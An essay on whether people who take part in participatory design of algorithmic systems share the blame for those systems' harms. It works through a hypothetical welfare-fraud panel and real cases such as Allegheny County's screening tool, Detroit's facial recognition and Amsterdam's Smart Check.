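# Participatory design and whether users share the blame for a system's harms

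## Many hands, participatory design and what responsibility means

Participatory design means making a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Those people may advise the designers, try out prototypes, vote on options or supply data. The practice developed in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, and designers now apply it to software, buildings, public services and machine learning (software that derives its rules from data). Supporters hope it will produce systems that work better and divide power more fairly between designers and everyone else. Participation may also affect who gets blamed when a system does harm. A user who helped make the system is, in one sense, one of its makers, and others may blame her for that reason.

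Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) raised this possibility in a single sentence, the fifth footnote of *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They write that participatory design adds users to the "many hands" behind a system, and that when harm occurs "it is possible to shift blame to harmed end-users who were involved". The footnote belongs to a passage on the machine-learning pipeline, the series of steps that leads to a working model. Some people decide what the model should predict and choose the data. Others pick a type of model, train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they chose. Still others deploy the model and monitor it. A harm can start at any stage. Builders also borrow ready-made models and code from other companies, so the number of contributors has no clear upper limit even before users take part in the design.

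The word "possible" could mean that people may get away with shifting the blame, or that shifting it would be fair. The context favours the first meaning, because Cooper and colleagues are listing barriers to accountability, the obstacles that keep blameworthy people from answering for harm, and they call this shift "an additional manifestation of the barrier". They give no actual case of it. The closest they come is a later remark on "the human user as scapegoat", where manufacturers accuse people of misusing a product and so draw attention away from an unclear or misleading design. Their example is Tesla's response to accidents involving its "AutoPilot" driving feature, but those drivers had only used the product, while the footnote concerns people who helped to make one. The footnote's claim is therefore best read as a plausible conjecture.

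To support the footnote, Cooper and colleagues cite *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020). Emanuel Moss co-wrote both papers. The citation supports half of the footnote's sentence, the claim that users are among the many hands. Sloane and colleagues define participants very broadly, including drivers whose phones feed traffic predictions, people who solve picture puzzles to prove to a website that they are human, and photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet, a dataset of millions of labelled images. They point out that much of this work is done without consent, acknowledgement or pay. If all these people count, almost anyone harmed by a machine-learning system may also have helped to make it.

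Sloane and colleagues, though, write nothing about blame. They warn against "participation-washing", or presenting weak or exploitative involvement as real participation. They observe, for instance, that consultation procedures in urban design often lend legitimacy to unjust plans. This abuse is related to shifting blame, but a city can cite a workshop to show that its plan is legitimate without blaming residents for the plan's failures. The inference that blame can move to users because they took part is Cooper and colleagues' own, and it needs a separate defence.

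### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a harm to which many people contributed. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole body at once, distorts the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging officials personally, by whether they contributed to the harm (the causal criterion) and whether their will was engaged in the right way (the volitional criterion). An official may answer the first by pleading that the policy would have gone ahead regardless, and the second by pleading that superiors left no choice.

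Thompson (2014) restated the criteria more fully in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, an article on disasters. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions are a cause of it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. He thinks these criteria apply more widely in large organisations than most people assume, provided that investigators describe the outcome narrowly enough. Even if nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", somebody may well have caused the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. He is similarly strict about ignorance. An executive cannot escape responsibility by pleading that nobody could foresee which drilling team would skip which procedure, because competent executives expect such lapses and guard against them.

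Thompson concedes, however, that even if an investigator identified every mistake and apportioned all the blame that anyone deserves, the disaster might still be larger than the sum of the faults. Many hands can therefore make it hard to find out who did what, and can also leave some harm that nobody's fault accounts for.

Adding users to the list affects these difficulties differently. If the difficulty is finding out who was at fault, ten more contributors make the inquiry longer but don't reduce the fault of anyone already on the list. If there is a remainder, people may be tempted to assign it to the users who took part in the design, because they are close at hand. Thompson would instead appoint particular people to oversee the structure of the organisation, so that next time it will be clear who failed.

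The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of the writers of the 2022 paper, had carried the problem into computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). As Cooper and colleagues recount it, she named four barriers to accountability:

- Many hands make it hard to tell which of a system's makers contributed to a harm and which of them were at fault.
- "Bugs" give developers an excuse, because they can present software errors as natural hazards that no one could have prevented.
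- The computer serves as a scapegoat when people blame the machine, which has no moral agency and so cannot bear blame.
- Ownership without liability is the position of companies that claim strong property rights in their software while their licence terms disclaim any duty to pay for the damage it does.

Software involves many hands at several levels. A company may have nobody in charge of all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write separate parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail too. Nissenbaum also noticed that the most visible and immediate causes of a mishap often lie away from where people made the decisions. Participation could widen that gap, because a users' vote is recorded and probably publicised, while an engineer's judgement that a certain error rate is tolerable may leave no public trace, even though it did more to determine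 what happened.

Cooper and colleagues think the barrier can be overcome. They call tracing harms through borrowed models an addressable technical challenge, and they recommend checks at each stage of the pipeline instead of one inspection at the end. They add that, in principle, most or all of the many hands could count as accountable. Their list of candidates ranges from dataset creators to vendors and operators but omits users.

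Someone who wants to call an organisation to account has to choose whom to address. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, distinguishes four strategies: address the organisation as a single body, address its head, pick any member to answer for everything, or judge each person by their actual contribution. Picking any member is quick, but Bovens thinks it is barely reconcilable with modern moral and legal practice. His illustration is a fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. A director ordered secret accounts, a finance head condoned them and a statistician merely processed data. All three belonged to the same organisation, but it would be absurd to treat them alike. He considers it morally far more adequate to judge people by what they actually did.

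Blaming a harmed user because she "was involved" resembles the strategy Bovens rejects. It relies on her membership of a panel rather than on what she did there.

### Participatory design in its original setting

Unions backed the first participants in participatory design. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace the field to Norway in the early 1970s, where computer professionals worked with members of the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give workers more influence over the computers arriving in their workplaces. Kristen Nygaard, who had helped to create the programming language SIMULA, worked with the union on a national agreement that gave unions rights in decisions about new technology. In Sweden, the DEMOS project sent researchers to a locomotive repair shop whose workers disliked management's new computerised planning system. The dispute began over the time allotted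 to tasks and led the union to investigate production planning for itself and bargain from its findings. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, recalls that he and his fellow researchers deliberately sided with the workers and rejected the view that workplace conflicts are misunderstandings that good analysis will clear up. Kuhn and Winograd credit these early participants with significant control over the outcome, but Ehn describes the limits of their legal power. Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 made employers negotiate before major changes but left the decision with them if talks failed. Later projects often adopted the techniques, such as mock-ups and role play, without the labour agreements, so "participation" now covers very different amounts of control.

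### The benefits example

In a hypothetical case, a city wants to catch welfare fraud. It buys a tool that gives every recipient a risk score, and it stops payments to anyone whose score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also causes more false alarms, where the tool marks honest people as suspect. The company that built the tool is the developer, and the city, which decides how to use it, is the deployer.

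The city invites ten welfare recipients to form a panel and asks them to choose between two settings. They learn that the stricter setting catches more fraud and raises more false alarms. The developer's engineers have tested both settings and know the error rates, but the panel never sees them. The panel votes 8 to 2 for the stricter setting, and the city adopts it.

Three people who have done nothing wrong then lose their benefits. Ana and Ben both sat on the panel, where Ana voted yes and Ben voted no. Nobody asked Carla. Suppose all three complain, and a city official answers, "Recipients chose this setting themselves."

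Strictly speaking, the tool's users are the caseworkers who consult the scores, and Ana, Ben and Carla are people it affects. Participatory design has always been concerned with both groups, and the worry in the footnote applies to both. The word "involved" is a bigger problem. Ben was as involved as Ana, since he attended the same meetings and cast a vote. If involvement alone were enough for blame, he would deserve blame for a decision he opposed. The official's answer fits Carla even less, because it applies to her only if the choice of eight people counts as the choice of every recipient in the city.

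### Five senses of responsibility

Whether the official is right that recipients share responsibility depends on what "responsibility" means, and at least five senses of the word are relevant to the case.

Causal responsibility is the weakest kind, since it means only having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one was at fault. Nissenbaum compared a computer that does harm to the bullet in a shooting, which plays an active causal part but intends nothing. Ana looks causally responsible for the false alarms, because she and seven others voted for the setting that produced them. This is open to dispute, since six votes made a majority and the setting would have passed without hers. Ben voted against it. Even Carla contributed, by the broad standard of Sloane and colleagues, if the engineers trained the tool on the city's old case files and hers was among them. Because causal responsibility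 is so easy to acquire, very little follows from having it.

Nissenbaum took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. As Cooper and colleagues summarize his view, a person is to blame for a harm when they caused it through faulty action. The fault may be intending the harm, knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of it, or failing to take due care. Both causation and fault presuppose the usual conditions of control and knowledge, which Thompson states negatively as the absence of compulsion and of ignorance.

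Being at fault is different from contributing to a harm. *Collective Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses Feinberg's example of a group of people who all drink too much and then drive home. Most arrive safely, but one injures somebody. Feinberg says this driver is guilty of more than the others but not necessarily more guilty. The others were also at fault, though they didn't contribute to the injury. Ana appears to be in the reverse position, since she contributed to a harm but it is not obvious that she did anything wrong.

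Ana knew that false alarms would rise, but she had no idea whether that meant three people or three thousand. Ignorance does not always excuse, as Thompson's remarks about executives show, and a critic could say she should have asked for the figures. But Thompson's standard applies to competent officials, who have both the duty and the means to anticipate failures. Ana had at most a duty to ask an obvious question. If she never thought to ask, that is perhaps a small fault, but if she asked and got no answer, the fault lies with whoever withheld the figures.

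She also had little control. She chose between two options that other people had drawn up. She could not vote to have a caseworker check each case before the payments stopped, because nobody had put that option to the panel.

Another approach to blame supports a similar conclusion. The philosopher Gary Watson, whom Cooper and colleagues discuss, holds that responsibility is partly a matter of what people may demand of one another and how they respond when someone falls short. Honest voting and reasonable attention seem about as much as anyone was entitled to demand of Ana, and nothing in the story suggests that she failed to give them. Participants can still deserve blame, however. If Ana had seen the error rates and voted yes in the hope that the tool would catch a neighbour she disliked, she would be to blame for what happened to other people.

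The qualification "other people" matters because blame in the ordinary moral sense is for wrongs to others. Ana's vote therefore raises two questions, whether she wronged Carla and whether she weakened her own complaint against the city by voting for the setting that later cost her the money. The official's reply treats these as one question, although answering one does not settle the other.

Liability is a duty, usually legal, to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist without fault. Parents may have to pay for damage that their young children do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions American sailors who lose their shore leave because several shipmates misbehaved. Hannah Arendt's *Collective Responsibility* (1987), a reply to Feinberg, insists that a person can be liable for things that he or she has not done, but cannot be guilty of them. People often confuse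 responsibility with liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Under a rule of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, the city or the developer might have to compensate all three victims even if every engineer had been careful. Ana does not acquire a duty to compensate Carla merely by having contributed, because some rule would have to impose that duty. Feinberg thought that members of a group accept liability for one another where they share interests and feel solidarity, as in a clan whose survival depends on sticking together. Ten people whom a city has picked for a panel are unlikely to be such a group.

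Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, more loosely, the public. The definition also requires that the actor may face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. An actor can owe an account without being at fault, and Cooper and colleagues note that the obligation may fall on people because of their rank, their wealth or their ability to explain what happened.

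They also argue that people harmed by blameworthy action almost always deserve a place in the forum. On this view, Ana, Ben and Carla are entitled to ask why their payments stopped, and what the city knew about the error rates when it adopted the setting. The city's reply, "Recipients chose this setting themselves", answers neither question and wrongly treats them as the ones who owe an explanation.

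Bovens would reject a claim by the city that the panel itself was a form of accountability. He criticises the European Commission for blurring accountability with consultation and participation, which supply opinions before a decision. Accountability, in his view, comes afterwards and involves justification, judgement and consequences. By his definition, a standing panel of recipients that met after the payments stopped would count as a forum only if it could question the city and pass a verdict, and if the city might face consequences as a result.

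Bovens does allow that people may owe an account of their own part in a decision. An interest group, for example, may have to explain to its members the position it took in negotiations. If Ana sat on the panel as a representative of the city's welfare recipients, Carla could fairly ask her why she voted yes. Ana would owe Carla an explanation because she represented her, but owing an explanation is much less serious than deserving blame. The city could not demand Ana's explanation as a substitute for its own.

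Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help put something right, and it implies no blame for what went wrong. Ana and Ben sat through the meetings and know how the city came to choose the setting, which might give them some reason to help change it, and this would be equally true if both had voted no.

The official's statement is persuasive because it blurs these senses of "responsible." Eight recipients voted for the setting, which supports the claim that recipients helped bring it about but is no evidence that they were at fault. People who accept the causal claim can easily go on to blame the recipients. Even if Ana were at fault, that would not excuse the people who knew the error rates and let the panel vote without seeing them.

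## How much control people who take part actually have

Ana's lack of control and knowledge is a strong reason not to blame her. But she is invented, and her case would be a poor guide to real ones if participants usually saw the test results and had the power to cancel the project. Research on participatory AI suggests that most participants have less say than Ana did.

### Forms and levels of participation

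Sloane and colleagues divide participation in machine learning into work, consultation and justice. Participation as work means producing and checking the data a system needs. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, observe that the people who do this work have no control over the arrangements that govern it. In participation as consultation, designers bring people in briefly, often for a workshop or online session, to discuss particular aspects of a system. In participation as justice, designers form a long partnership with marginalised communities throughout a system's development, aiming to correct structural harms.

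These labels describe how organisers and participants relate, but blame depends more on what participants could decide. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein ranked participation by power on a "ladder" of eight rungs, from nonparticipation through tokenism to citizen power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on Arnstein and nine traditions of participatory work for a shorter scale, in which organisers consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the project. It defines these modes mainly by what participants do. The table adds what each mode implies about participants' knowledge and their ability to refuse, and its first row covers participation as work for comparison.

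| Mode | What participants decide | What they know | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Nothing about the system | Perhaps not even that the system exists | Often nothing, because nobody asks them |
| Consult | Nothing; they state preferences, for instance by ranking policies | What the organisers put in the question | To answer |
| Include | Which of several ready-made options they favour, after discussion | The options, and the arguments they hear | One option, but not the whole set |
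| Collaborate | What the candidate designs look like | How the designs work, at least in outline | A feature or a design, before the final choice |
| Own | The procedure and the outcome | Whatever they choose to find out | The whole project |

On this scale, the city included its panel. Ana and the others could vote for either setting, but they could not add a third or reject both. The city followed their vote, which gave them more influence than people whose preferences go into a report. But Delgado and colleagues cite some critics who call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate options that others have defined. Ready-made options may also leave out what people want, as these did if Ana wanted a caseworker's check.

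Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership. Owning a project takes a lot of time, and a welfare recipient may reasonably prefer only to give an opinion. But someone who does that leaves the decisions, and much of the responsibility for them, to other people.

### What researchers have found

Delgado and colleagues used their scale to classify 80 research papers whose writers reported designing an AI system with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the writers. Most of the projects consulted people. Participants had input into the user interface in all 80 projects, such as how the system explains its outputs, but they had input into the model itself in only eight. That input could concern the type of model, the information it considers, the goal engineers set for it, or the threshold at which a score leads to a decision. The benefits panel voted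 on such a threshold, so Ana had a kind of influence that nine out of ten of these projects did not offer.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because of how Delgado and colleagues chose their papers, since a team whose participants had talked it out of using AI would probably not have published a paper on designing an AI system. In the interviews, which are better evidence, researchers in companies, universities and public bodies said they could often discuss with participants how to deploy a system, but not whether to deploy it.

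Most contact was also brief. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Community members stayed involved from beginning to end in three of the 80 projects, and project leaders chose most or all of the participants in 74. A single meeting limits what participants can know as well as what they can decide. If a team holds its workshop before building the model, it has no error rates to show participants, and those who never come back will not learn what the tests found. Participants can end up as ignorant as Ana even if nobody conceals anything from them. Lupetti and colleagues also point to a widespread belief, even among experts, that algorithms are too complex to explain, which leaves other people without the means to deliberate about them.

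The people Delgado and colleagues interviewed had modest expectations of participation in commercial settings. One industry researcher said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time and defended this as better than nothing. Another had to include people who mattered to the business, in addition to those the team first had in mind. An academic was "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted. Twelve interviews, published in 2023, can't establish what is normal in the industry. But the interviewees had chosen to work with participants and then written about it, so they probably gave participants more say than the average developer would.

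One of the 12 described a project in which volunteers had to allocate resources so often that nobody could vote on every decision, so the researchers selected participants to train models that would decide in their place. This separates influence from control in an unusual way, because a participant who trains a model may influence every later decision without knowing about any of them.

More recent surveys give little reason to think that participants have gained much control since then. Lupetti and colleagues searched leading venues in human-computer interaction for papers on participatory AI that also dealt with design and justice, published between January 2019 and July 2025, and narrowed 202 results to 26. The largest group, ten papers according to the references they list, involved an "informing" relationship, in which researchers and participants exchange information about a system.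 Five papers tried to share power in a partnership or argued for doing so, even though a search for justice should favour such projects. These counts are rough, because many of the papers are theoretical and few explain how participation worked, so the reviewers often had to infer it. Eighteen of the 26 concentrate on defining the problem, a stage when participants can still make a difference but can't yet know how the finished system performs.

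In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) included 131 projects from around the world, all with public documents describing some way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions. Of these, 39 were community-led, 26 involved co-design and only six were public consultations. Because projects without such influence were excluded, the figures can't show how common it is, and Mushkani warns against reading them as estimates for the whole field.

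The collection is more useful for showing where participants have influence, if they have any. They helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but had a role in training the model in 16 and in developing it in nine. Fifty-seven projects involved them in evaluation, which may have given them a better chance to see how the system fails.

Participants in the typical project could therefore be at fault for rather little. They might deserve some of the blame if they recommended a confusing screen against good advice and it caused caseworkers to misread a risk score. They could hardly deserve blame for a false-alarm rate they had no chance to set or see.

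### Participation-washing and the written record

An organisation that exaggerates how much say people had also exaggerates how much responsibility they could bear. Participation-washing can have this effect without any intent to deceive, and Lupetti and colleagues observe that it often results from well-intentioned projects. An academic who worked on social-welfare systems told Delgado and colleagues that sometimes the most a researcher could do was talk "to a bunch of people", and added, "we call it 'human-centered design'".

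In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that weak participation persists, despite years of criticism, because of how public agencies keep records. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it records participation under headings chosen beforehand, such as attendance, coded feedback and compliance. Demands to abandon the system and testimony about a wider injustice fit none of these headings, so the agency ends up with a thorough record of the input that is easiest to accommodate. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify social life to administer it.

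They base the argument on 22 documents from three American cases, including procurement papers, evaluations, ordinances and, for each case, one text by a community group. They noted whether the writers quoted residents, paraphrased them, counted them or left them out, where in the document residents' views appeared, and which words described the residents' contribution and the official decision. They also looked for objections that residents had raised elsewhere but the official documents left out.

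In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool, which scores families for risk when someone calls the child-welfare hotline to allege maltreatment. In a 2019 FAQ, the county called community engagement "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project. According to an evaluation, the county consulted its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, among others. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which the scored families appear as participants.

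At community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. Other researchers who spoke to affected families had recorded a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. The official documents contain no reply to this objection. An external ethics review praised the tool's accuracy but did not address whether poverty should count as evidence of risk. Some parents may have attended the meetings without being mentioned in these documents, but a county that kept no record of what parents said could hardly claim later that they had accepted the tool.

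The staff who used the scores had more control over the results than anyone at those meetings, but that control came from their jobs and not from any part they had played in the design. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis that compared how often Black and white children's cases went forward after a call. The algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity, which staff reduced to 9% by using their own judgement.

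Detroit's police added facial recognition to Project Green Light, a surveillance programme, under a 2017 contract that the city signed without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents testified at several council hearings. In September 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one councilmember defended his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that councilmembers treated a charge about racial surveillance as one preference to weigh against others.

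Campaigners then won an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. The ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council approves in closed session. Petty predicted that the police would use the exception repeatedly to get round the rule, and said she was "beyond exhausted".

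Detroit supports the theory less well than Pandey and Saxena suggest. Their document for the 2020 hearing is a news report by the broadcaster WDET, which quotes Petty and clearly shows the opposition. The demand reached the public record, but the council voted against it. Detroit is therefore better evidence that participants lacked power than that officials left the participants' refusal out of the record.

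Residents had a stronger position in Oakland, where organisers had fought a planned surveillance centre and won a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under the city's ordinance, the police cannot acquire surveillance technology until the city council has considered the commission's recommendation, found that the benefits outweigh the costs, and given its approval. The power to refuse belongs to the elected council, which does not have to follow the commission's advice, although Pandey and Saxena describe the arrangement as a binding power to refuse. The commission's nine volunteers also had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's office had withheld documents the volunteers requested.

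Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to power that residents had built outside the police department, much as Scandinavian workers relied on their unions. They think Arnstein made the same point in 1969, and that designers largely forgot it once they began using her ladder of participation to rate projects.

From these cases, Pandey and Saxena conclude that consultation can be mistaken for consent, the point that matters most for blame. An agency can truthfully say that it consulted the community. If its files contain attendance figures and answered questions, but no demand to abandon the project, a later reader may take the lack of a recorded refusal as agreement. The official in the benefits example could sincerely say, "Recipients chose this setting themselves." The minutes would show a vote of 8 to 2 between two settings, with no option to reject both.

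The documents support some steps of this argument better than others. Allegheny's papers show officials counting meetings while leaving out most of what people said there. The final step has less evidence, since the passages that Pandey and Saxena quote show agencies claiming engagement rather than consent. Their method is also interpretive. Two researchers coded the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but didn't report how often they had initially agreed. To decide that something was missing from a text, they had to judge what should have been there. They chose the three cases because they differed, not because they were typical, so the study can't show how often agencies lose objections in this way.

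### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, people with a formal right to advise the city on welfare told it to stop work on Smart Check, a real tool much like the one in the benefits example, but the city went ahead with a trial. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, traces the tool's history. The city began designing it in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. The tool scored applicants on 15 characteristics, including their assets and whether they had received benefits before. A high score did not automatically stop anyone's money, but an investigation could delay payments that people badly needed.

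The city already had a body to consult, the Participation Council, established by Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015). The council had up to 15 members, with at least a third of the seats for welfare clients who spoke for themselves. Members could offer advice without being asked. Officials had to keep them properly informed, and the city's executive had to address their advice explicitly in its decisions. The city also had to ensure that clients suffered no disadvantage because of their membership, which protected people who might criticise the office that paid them. But the council could not stop a project, and one of its official purposes was to increase support for the way the city carried out welfare law, even though members might want to oppose it.

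The council's members learned much more than Ana did. According to the city's own description of the project on Open Research Amsterdam, the developers gave them a detailed presentation at the end of 2021 on the algorithm's purpose, the data and factors it used, an analysis of its bias and its effect on the work of staff. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered the use of a person's age as a sign of fraud discriminatory, and it objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. Members also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

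The city accepted some of the criticism but rejected the conclusion. Developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and continued developing the tool. In May 2022, two months after the council gave its advice, the city's analysts ran the initial model and found heavy bias against migrants and men. They adjusted the training data to correct the bias, and in 2023 the city tried the tool on nearly 1,600 real applications.

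The council was in an odder position than Ben, whose vote against the stricter setting changed nothing. The council wanted the city to abandon the algorithm, but the developers used its objections to improve the design. If influencing a design were enough for blame, the council's members would share the blame for the trial because the city had listened to some of what they said.

Accounts of the trial conflict. According to Open Research Amsterdam, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Pulitzer Center reports that the tool flagged more applicants instead of fewer, was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed scrutiny, and was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The journalists had obtained several versions of the algorithm and data on how it assessed real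 applicants, so their account probably deserves more weight than the city's short summary of its own project.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April. It is unclear how much the Participation Council's advice contributed to the decision. Earlier that November, an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had recommended ending the project, and the trial itself had given the city reasons to stop.

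The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation which found that the system was not working properly, and does not link the abolition to Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor, which again can only advise. Members of the old council cannot join the new one because the city wants other people to have a turn.

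Only some of the city's records include the Participation Council's advice to stop. The full project description gives the advice and the reasons for it. The public entry for Smart Check, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists several impact assessments but does not mention the council. A shorter summary on Open Research Amsterdam credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm" but leaves out the advice to stop. Anyone who read only that summary could easily suppose that the welfare recipients who helped with the algorithm had approved of it.

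## The argument that participation spreads blame to users

The footnote that raised the worry about harmed users warns that blame can move to them but does not explain how it would get there. A developer who wanted to defend the move could argue like this:

1. Participants contributed to the system's design.
2. Anyone who contributed to a harmful design is one of the many hands behind the harm.
3. Each of the many hands bears some of the blame.
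4. So participants bear some of the blame, including any whom the system harms.
5. The more people bear blame for a harm, the less each of them bears.
6. So the developer bears less blame than it would have borne without participants.

Cooper and colleagues do not endorse this argument. They worry that others will escape blame by using something like it. The official's remark that "recipients chose this setting themselves" is a short version, with the city in the developer's place. Steps 1 to 4 are meant to show that participants share the blame, and the last two that the developer is therefore less to blame. Someone could accept that Ana is partly to blame and still deny that this makes the developer any less blameworthy.

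### From taking part to being at fault

Step 1, that participants contributed to the design, wrongly equates attendance with influence. Ben came to every meeting, but if he had stayed at home, the panel would have voted 8 to 1 and the city would have adopted the same setting. Ana had some influence through her vote and anything she said that persuaded others. Carla attended nothing, but if the engineers trained the tool on her old case file, she may have shaped it more than Ben did. Sloane and colleagues point out that people change machine-learning models just by using them, and that one unexpected click can alter a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

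A defender can reply that people sometimes influence decisions even when they are outvoted. If the city's rules required ten members for a valid vote, Ben helped make the vote valid by attending, and the city could announce afterwards that a full panel had considered the matter. He did make a small contribution, but it is hard to see it as a fault, because he could vote no only by attending.

Step 2 counts anyone who contributed to a harmful design among the many hands, even if they worked only on a harmless part of it. Suppose Ben had persuaded the city to print the tool's letters in larger type. He would have helped to design the system, but the type size would not have stopped anyone's payments. The defender could answer that the parts of a system affect one another. Perhaps the clearer letters convinced the city that it no longer needed to telephone people before stopping their payments.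 Ben's suggestion would then have contributed to the harm, but an investigator would have to find that connection and could not assume it just because he had made a suggestion.

The argument fails most clearly at step 3, the claim that each of the many hands bears some blame, because blame requires a fault as well as a contribution. Ana is one of the many hands, and on a generous view so are Ben and Carla, but that doesn't show that any of them was at fault.

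Some support for step 3 comes from "The Rules", a set of five principles about responsibility for computing. Volunteers began drafting it in 2010. More than 50 people from nine countries had signed it by the time *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) examined what it implies about trust. Under the first rule, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. The rule doesn't exempt amateurs, so if voting on a setting counts as designing, Ana is responsible for the false alarms along with the engineers.

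However, the second rule makes people answerable for an artifact's effects only as far as they personally could reasonably foresee them. Ana could foresee that some honest people would lose money. The engineers, who had the test results, could foresee roughly how many. Carla could foresee none of this, because she did not know anyone was using her file. Being answerable for an effect may also only mean having to explain your part in it. So even if a document holds every designer responsible, it does not follow that all of them are to blame, and under this rule the engineers are answerable for far more than Ana.

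The best defence of step 3 is a case in which a participant really did something wrong. Suppose Ana once worked in the benefits office and knew that it often mixed up the records of people with the same name. She says nothing at the meeting because it is late and she wants to go home. The tool later flags Carla because the city has merged her record with a stranger's. Ana knew of a danger to other people, could have mentioned it with almost no effort, and had joined a panel meant to collect such information. She deserves some blame for what happened to Carla, and she would deserve more if somebody had asked her about the records and she had lied. The tool later stopped Ana's payments too, but being harmed by the problem does not remove her blame for keeping quiet about it.

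This case shows that participants can be to blame, but not that all of them are. Ana is to blame because she stayed silent. To blame the other nine members as well, a critic would have to find something that each of them did or failed to do. The conclusion in step 4 should therefore read that participants bear some of the blame if they contributed to the harm through a fault of their own, and this is equally true of engineers and city officials.

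### Whether blame is a fixed sum

The second half of the argument depends on the assumption that a fixed amount of blame is divided among the people responsible, so each person deserves less when more people are involved. Suppose one engineer knew the error rates and decided not to show them to the panel, and a colleague who also knew them separately made the same decision. The colleague's decision doesn't change what the first engineer knew, her chance to speak, or her silence, so it is hard to see why she should deserve less blame because of it.

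The philosopher Michael Zimmerman made the general point in 1985 that a person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved, and The Rules apply it to computing. Under the second rule, as Grodzinsky and colleagues quote it, shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game". If responsibility did shrink this way, a developer could reduce its own blame by inviting a hundred recipients onto the panel instead of ten, even if the tool remained just as dangerous.

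A more careful defender would talk about causes instead of numbers of people. Suppose Carla's score passed the cut-off because the developer's faulty formula added five points and a clerk's typing error added another five, and neither mistake would have been enough alone. The developer then only partly caused Carla's loss, so perhaps it is less responsible than if its formula had been enough by itself. Zimmerman denied even this, but other philosophers accept it. If those philosophers are right, the developer is less responsible because its own contribution was smaller, not because the clerk is guilty. Had a power cut corrupted Carla's record and added the same five points, the developer's contribution would have been just as small, even though nobody else would have been to blame.

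As a second cause of the harm, the panel's vote helps the developer's case less than the clerk's error does. The harm did depend on the vote, since the city would have used the milder setting if the panel had preferred it. But the engineers didn't give the panel the error rates, and that omission helped to produce the vote that the developer now wants to count against the panel.

A participant who misleads the developer can reduce the developer's blame. Suppose the developer plans to let people contest a score by post before their payments stop, so it asks the panel whether recipients open letters from the city. Ana says they do, although she knows that most of her neighbours throw the letters away. The developer believes her and builds the system around the letters. It now has an excuse, because it acted on information it had some reason to trust. This is probably the best case for step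 6, but it does not show that there is a fixed sum of blame to divide. A printing error in a survey could have given the developer the same false belief and the same excuse, with no liar to blame. The excuse is also limited, because a competent developer would not rely on one person's word about something so easy to check.

The fixed sum seems natural partly because it is correct for compensation. If Carla lost 900 euros and Ana pays her 100, the city and the developer together owe her the other 800, since the total repaid should not exceed the loss. People also talk of "sharing" blame, so they can easily assume that it divides in the same way. Whether anyone can put a number on a participant's share of responsibility is a separate question, and a long list of contributors would not be enough to justify a low number for the developer.

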